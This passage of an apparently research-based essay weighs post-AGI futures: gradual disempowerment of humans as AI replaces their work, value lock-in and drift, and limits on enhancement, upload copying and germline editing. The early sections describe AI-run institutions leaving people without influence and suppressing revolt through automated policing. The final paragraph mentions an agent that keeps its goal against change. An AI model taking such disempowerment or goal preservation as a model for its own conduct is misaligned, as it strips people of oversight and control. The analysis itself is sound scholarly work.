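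Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working for them, and think the second may matter more. First, people steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy something. Second, institutions depend on people to function. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order.

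If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the dependence disappears. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and planners may fall behind its rivals. This can happen without any manager or minister wanting people to matter less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so can be less attentive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

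Culture might change in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities holding it used to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation, it could do more harm before dying out.

The milder outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Governments could prevent that by paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

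The change may begin with people who use AI, before AI acts alone. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams produce more but their work expresses the users' values less faithfully, important work could gradually move away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it. The same reasoning would apply to a town where enhanced people or uploads did all the important work.

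People often delegate decisions and take them back when they go badly, so delegation alone does not make disempowerment permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues make a much stronger case for the loss of influence than for the impossibility of recovery.

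### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such gradual scenarios are "insufficiently sociologically specified". They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and they give the public almost no active role. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People may also act before the technology arrives. If enough of them expect AI to take over, their resistance could prevent it. Countries with different laws and histories would also respond differently, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

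The complaint is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do explain that people would lose influence because institutions would no longer need them. They also consider revolt, and argue that automated surveillance and policing could stop it. But they don't explain why people would wait that long to revolt. Jedlička is right about this gap, and it weakens the case for a "global and permanent" loss.

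But the historical examples help less than they seem to. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters had power because the studios needed scripts, and that kind of power would disappear. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people, but the harm may not be obvious by then. Differences between countries could leave some places where people keep control, but they also supply the variation on which selection acts. If the countries that keep people in charge grow more slowly and can't defend themselves, their example may not last.

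In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to show with a simulation how this disempowerment could happen. In the simulation, governments keep responding to visible crises, lose the staff who could plan ahead, and rely more and more on AI. Ordinary safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. The simulation can show that this story is consistent, but its dates follow from its own equations and are weak evidence about real governments.

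Jedlička doesn't offer a rival forecast, and accepts that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt. That seems a fair statement of what we know, since nobody has measured how strong the pressure toward gradual disempowerment would be compared with the resistance to it.

### Convictions that can't change

Altered minds might also stop changing. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), suggests that people may one day choose exactly what to believe and want, and that some will make their choice permanent. A religious believer might make her faith immune to any evidence. A member of a political party might prove his loyalty by giving himself a permanent preference for the party. Other members might feel obliged to do the same, since anyone who could still change his mind would look unreliable.

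These people would stay changed even if nobody stopped them from changing back. Someone who wants to obey a certain teacher, and also wants to keep wanting this, will refuse any edit that would free him. A guarantee that edits can be reversed does little about this kind of irreversibility.

Giving up the ability to change one's mind could spread through a population even if fixed minds had no advantage in growth. Suppose people no longer die, and each year 1 percent of those who can still change their minds permanently give up the ability. Half the population will have done so after 69 years, and 90 percent after about 230. In the past, new generations brought new values, but people who design their children's preferences could end that too. MacAskill worries that this would entrench whatever moral mistakes were common at the time.

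In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine whether a whole civilization could reach lock-in, where the state of the world or its ruling values can no longer be changed in practice. They say lock-in happens when uncertainty about the long run drops sharply because far fewer outcomes remain possible. They think AI could make it technically feasible for lock-in to last millions of years. A digital mind can be stored without errors, so an institution could restart an original copy and ask it whether the institution's current rulings still match its founding values.

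The institution could also let many copies vote. If each of 11 copies independently had a 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be about 0.03 percent. Voting protects against random drift but not against an argument that persuades all 11 copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a very cautious institution might therefore prevent its members from doing philosophy.

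They claim such stability is possible, not that people will choose it. It also might not last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson points out that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

### Values that drift without limit

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of MacAskill's summary objected that self-modification and designed beings should make the future less stable. If people can edit their values easily, they may do so often, and each edit will affect which edits they want next. An AI that faithfully gives people what they want wouldn't stop this, because the edits change what they want.

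Each generation might approve every change it made, while the first generation would have been horrified by the result. This is the Gandhi problem, except that nobody is paid to change and the changes have no particular direction. If each edit moves a society's values by one unit in a random direction, their typical distance from the starting point after 100 edits is 10 units. A random walk on a line or a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but on a three-dimensional grid the chance is only about one in three, and it falls further as dimensions are added. Values can differ in far more than three ways, so they probably won't return to where they started.

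Bostrom suggests guarding against drift with "safety pacts". Before enhancing herself, the woman could give friends the power to reverse the change if they believed she would not have approved of it beforehand. An upload could appoint an unmodified copy of herself as the overseer. The copy would catch changes she would have hated, but it would also reverse improvements that only the enhanced woman could appreciate. Strict enough oversight would fix her values as firmly as the believer fixed her faith.

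Drift in a society's values can end in lock-in. A society that keeps editing its values may at some point adopt one that leads its members to refuse further edits. Once they all refuse, no comparable process restarts change. So if both drift and lock-in are possible, drift may be temporary, and the values that last may be the ones people happened to hold when they closed off further changes.

Competition complicates this because it could shrink the share of minds with fixed convictions. If they grew more slowly than flexible minds, by the same margin that separated the gardeners from the workers, they would fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent in the same 97 periods. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether natural selection would still act if several immortal powers locked in different values. It would, if some of those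 values helped their holders to grow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe one way to avoid this selection. If AI systems can pursue any final goal equally well, a person who loves gardens can have her AI systems compete as hard as anyone's and spend the proceeds on gardens later. Her values would then not slow her growth, provided she was willing to put off the gardening.

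## Which limits on irreversible choices could be justified

A government could protect the gardeners by limiting how often workers copy themselves, and the woman of forty by making her wait. Either rule would stop adults from doing what they want with their own minds, which some people think nobody has the right to do.

### The case for no limits

In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a right to modify oneself as one wishes. He argues that people have a right to live and to seek happiness, that both require freedom, and that people can't be free if others control their bodies. He also argues that freedom of thought must include the freedom to change one's brain, since thinking depends on the brain. The right is negative, so nobody may stop a man from turning his skin green or force him to do it, but nobody has to help him either.

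Sandberg's best argument is about coercion. A health official might want to save money by curing every disabled person, including those who have built their lives around a disability and don't want a cure. A ban on forced treatment wouldn't fully protect them, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible and a waste of public money. Sandberg thinks a right to change and a right to stay the same should go together, so that people who want one will help defend the other. He adds that a government's mistakes affect a whole society, rather than just the person who made them.

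That is true of green skin but not of either enhancement game, where each acceptance made life harder for the neighbors. He also expects a society that values diversity to include plenty of people who refuse. But more tolerant neighbors would not have helped the last person to refuse in the second game, who lost 3.96 because schools and employers had adapted to everyone else.

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside "deliberate changes in the motivational systems of the brain" as a difficult case. So even his broad defense of freedom doesn't clearly cover the clinic that edits desires.

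### Communities that people may leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a framework in which people may found any community they like, with rules as strict as they like, as long as members can leave. One community might upload all its members and another might forbid implants. Nozick doubts that any one way of life would suit everyone. He expects people to try different communities and leave the ones they dislike, so bad communities lose their members.

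Nozick's framework works only if people in a bad community come to want to leave. Suppose two new communities each gain 100 members a year. In one, a tenth of the members leave every year. The other edits its newcomers so that they never want to leave. After 20 years the first has about 880 members and the second has 2,000, even if life in the second is worse. The framework could forbid edits that remove the wish to leave, but an edit that made people love the community's way of life would have the same effect.

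In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we usually let people do as they choose because we care about their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all further use of it. Robert Nozick disagreed, believing that a free system would allow the sale.

Mill's argument seems to count against an edit that would leave a person unable to want anything except what her community wants. It counts less against uploading, because an upload who was still the same person could go on making choices. But his remedy, refusing to enforce the contract, is hard to apply to either. It can free a slave who runs away, because the owner needs the courts to bring him back, but a clinic doesn't need the courts to keep a patient who doesn't want to leave. To protect her, the government would have to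 forbid the procedure in advance, which interferes with her much more than refusing to enforce a contract.

### Six measures and their costs

Most of the possible limits are milder than a ban. Each addresses a different problem.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Haste, and influence that soon fades | Some people suffer or die while they wait |
| Reversible trial | Not knowing what the new life is like | Some people must return against their will |
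| Staged access, with independent study | Unknown risks | Years of delay, and harm to some volunteers |
| Cap or tax | Harm to other people | Someone has to measure the harm |
| Limit on copying | Selection, and elections won by copying | Inspectors need access to computers everywhere |
| Keeping a share of humanity unchanged | Having no way back | The enhanced have to support those who refuse |

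A waiting period is the least burdensome limit. The shift in values that people showed after talking to a chatbot faded within minutes, so even a week's wait would guard against that kind of influence. It would do little about an assistant that had been influencing someone for years, and a patient with a week to live would need an exemption.

A trial works best if the clinic reverses it automatically. If the clinic asks the enhanced woman after a month whether she wants to go back, she will decide by her new values. Restoring her first lets her decide by her old values, using her memories of the month. At the end of the month she might beg to stay enhanced, and the clinic would have to refuse. Refusing her then is easier to defend than holding her to a lifelong promise, because she agreed to the reversal and can soon choose again. Her memories may be a poor guide, though, if she remembers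 that mathematics was wonderful but no longer understands why. Destructive uploading can't be trialled at all, because it destroys the brain that the clinic would need to restore.

With staged access, a small group goes first and researchers who don't work for the clinic follow them for years. If 100 volunteers all do well, we can be 95 percent confident only that the risk of disaster is below about 3 percent, because at a 3 percent risk all 100 would still do well about one time in 20. Lowering that bound to 0.3 percent would take about 1,000 volunteers who all do well. Small stages also help in the second game, because refusing remains the better choice for everyone else as long as fewer than 25 people have accepted.

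A tax suits the first game, in which each acceptance harms the neighbors by a total of 4.95. If the woman had to pay that much, she would lose 2 by accepting instead of gaining 2.95, so she would refuse. If enhanced people also benefit everyone in town by 4 times their share of the population, the net harm to her neighbors falls to 0.99. A tax of that size still leaves her 2 better off, so she accepts, and so does everyone else. After the town shares out the tax revenue, each person ends up at 2, whereas a ban would have kept them all at 0. If the town isn't sure how large the harm is, it should start with a high tax, because it can lower the tax later but can't undo the enhancements that a low tax would have allowed.

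A limit on copying uploads has to work almost everywhere. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. Even if doubling took a week, 1,000 uploads beyond the reach of the law would outnumber a million law-abiding ones within ten weeks, provided they could get enough computers.

Keeping part of humanity unchanged would preserve people who could judge the results by the old values, and a population that could start again if things went badly for the enhanced. They would have to be volunteers, and supporting them might cost little. When 90 people in the second game are enhanced, each of the other ten gets −3.6 by refusing and would get −1 by accepting. Paying each of them 2.6 would make refusing just as good, at a cost of about 0.29 to each enhanced person. Bostrom explains why people probably wouldn't pay this voluntarily. Millions of people may want ordinary ways of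 life to survive, but each knows that her own contribution will make almost no difference, so she spends the money on something else. Taxes could solve that, but the volunteers' children never agreed to stay unchanged, and if they are free to leave, the group may shrink in every generation.

### One authority for the whole world

Bostrom argues that measures like these can't control selection unless a single authority applies them. If competition among uploads would eliminate consciousness or joy, he thinks we could stop it only by preventing the fast-growing kinds of mind from appearing or by changing which kinds do well.

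He rejects relying on prevention alone. It might require banning all experiments, enhancement and social change, which would produce a "fossilized world". It would also come too late to stop people who already want to copy themselves. He therefore prefers to change incentives. A government could tax uploads who outsource their abilities and subsidize minds that stay more or less human. He thinks this would sacrifice fewer benefits than a ban, because people could still outsource tasks where doing so helped most.

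But a country that did this alone would produce less than its rivals, and they would eventually overtake it. Its leaders might drop the policy before then if they saw this coming. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top, could succeed. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. It might interfere very little in ordinary life and could allow plenty of useful machines that feel nothing.

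The obvious danger of a singleton is concentrated power. Bostrom himself warns that it might make an oppressive regime global and permanent, with no other country to flee to. Suppose unchecked selection has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, and a singleton would cut that to 5 percent but have a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the singleton reduces the total risk from 30 to 25 percent, but if the chance of tyranny were 30 percent, it would raise the total to 35. Nobody knows the real numbers. Founding a singleton might also be irreversible, so the argument from option value gives us a reason to wait until we know whether selection is that dangerous, though by then the fastest copiers might be too powerful to control.

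### The long reflection

In passages that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill suggests that humanity should pause for a "long reflection" before it does anything irreversible on a large scale. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a good life and a good society are, for many centuries if necessary, before locking in any values or spreading across the stars. In the meantime, he wants to protect free speech and encourage a variety of political systems. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. He admits that this is paradoxical, because we would have to lock in some institutions to keep our values from being locked in.

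Hanson grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt. But he doubts that expert deliberation has changed people's values much, so he doesn't expect much from it in future. His more serious criticism is that any power strong enough to hold back competition for centuries could itself freeze values. Competition might eventually make everyone's values alike, but he expects a central regulator to do this much faster. He suspects that many people who want such a regulator think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose the competition.

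This criticism seems right about the institutions, even if Hanson is too pessimistic about debate. The officials in charge of a long reflection would have to decide when it was over, and they would lose their power by ending it. If they never ended it, the world would stagnate.

People would also die during the delay, about 60 million each year at the current rate. If uploading or enhancement could have saved them, a century of reflection would lead to about 6 billion preventable deaths. An exemption for the dying seems fair, but almost everyone would eventually qualify for it. If everyone who would otherwise have died became an upload instead, after about 140 years there would be more uploads than there are people alive today. The exemption would therefore slow the change without preventing it, and uploads might make up most of the population before humanity had decided whether uploading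 was a good idea.

### A test case: heritable genome editing

Governments already restrict one technology that could permanently change human beings. Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. Unlike the woman, the child can't consent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

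Making gene-edited babies is illegal in the United States and many other countries, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. The American ban is fragile. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that it rests on about 100 words that Congress has added to spending bills every year for about a decade. Those words prevent the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve clinical trials, from considering any that involve edited embryos. NPR (2025) reported in August that some observers thought the ban might not last, given the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for fertility treatment. It was still in force in September 2026, when *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics, a start-up that hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

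Many scientists want to keep the restrictions on heritable gene editing. In May 2025 three professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. In an editorial quoted by Undark, they estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would "take much more than a decade" and warned that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight.

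Some companies have looked for ways around the rules. Preventive, a start-up, considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Undark. NewsNation reports that the company denied trying to create a baby and said it was doing only preclinical research. A founder of Bootstrap Bio said it might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. At a conference in California in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded group could probably do it in one to two years. Cathy Tie, who founded Origin Genomics, has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way past the federal bans. The source for this is *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the Center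 for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against such editing. Tie's company has said it will operate only in the United States and obey the applicable regulations.

The bans have mostly held so far, but they depend on enforcement by every country that has the necessary clinics. A limit on copying uploads would be even harder to maintain, because a company wouldn't need clinics or pregnant women to make copies.

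The American pause also hasn't produced as much knowledge as it could have. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society, told Undark that the ban had "held a line" and allowed time for discussion, but that the discussion has a long way to go and scientists are losing interest in it. A separate federal rule stops the government from funding research on human embryos, even though that research is one of the best ways to learn more during the pause.

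Research can't answer every question in advance. Embryologists can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, and editing may change some cells but not others, so nobody can be sure before a pregnancy begins that the editing has worked. Somebody has to go first, and we could have learned a lot from the people who already have. Staged access would have required an independent evaluation of their condition from the start. He Jiankui says his experiment led to three healthy children, but The New York Times (2026) reports that their condition has never been independently evaluated.

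For now, the delay deprives few families of the chance to have a healthy child. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, described in Undark, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. It may be able to help thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common. Berry concluded that the technology is useful only for enhancement. Hurlbut expects many parents to use it reluctantly. For example, a parent who has suffered racial discrimination might feel obliged to change a future child's skin color. That resembles the second game, where people accept something they would rather nobody had.

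According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that the case for banning germline edits is weaker if scientists can make them reversible. A reliable way to undo an edit would answer the worry that one mistake could spread through all later generations. But if the edit had affected how a child's brain developed, restoring the original gene at 18 would not produce the brain the child would otherwise have had.

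### Checking for bias towards the status quo

People may support limits simply because they are used to things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which California electricity customers chose between combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their service and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

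Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. Under the reversal test, she must also say whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that our present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be quite a coincidence, so she has to explain it. If she can't, she is probably biased toward the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons why it might be best to keep a human trait at its current level. Evolution may have found the best level. The cost of changing may be too high, as it might be if the United States adopted the metric system. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or the change may turn us into different people, so that it doesn't benefit anyone who exists now. They think none of the four justifies rejecting a safe increase in intelligence, but they accept that making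 everyone four inches taller might be pointless, since people would have to replace their clothes and buildings for no benefit.

A second version of the test deals with the drawbacks of making a change. Suppose a poison in the water will cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy can raise people's intelligence just enough to compensate. Most of us would use the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that. But if it is good to end up cleverer this way, it is hard to see why using the therapy would be bad if there had never been any poison.

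Bostrom and Ord also suggest applying the test to policies. The limits discussed here do quite well on it if their supporters give the right reasons.

| Limit | Does it pass? |
|---|---|
| Waiting periods, trials and staged access | Yes. The reason for them is risk, and they would make just as much sense for a procedure that lowered intelligence |
| Cap or tax | Yes, if it depends on measured harm to others |
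| Limit on copying | Yes, if the aim is to keep the population from outgrowing the economy, whatever today's growth rate is |
| Keeping a share unchanged | Yes as insurance; no if the claim is that today's abilities are ideal |
| Single world authority | It would change the status quo, so its opponents have to explain why neither more nor less central power would be better. They can point to the risk of permanent tyranny |
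| Long reflection | Yes, if its supporters would also tell an already enhanced humanity to pause before its next irreversible step |
| Permanent ban on safe, moderate enhancement | Probably not |

The test is less useful for the offer the woman actually received. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie between the current level and the proposed one when the two are far apart. A little more intelligence might be good for her even if many times more would be too much.

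It also can't show whether she is biased when she refuses to have her desires edited. She could say that it would be bad to care less about her family, and also bad to care so much more that she neglected everything else. Her present values would then look like the best possible ones, but this time that is no coincidence, because she is using them to judge. Omohundro's book-loving agent could give the same explanation for keeping its goal, and so could an agent that loved burning books.
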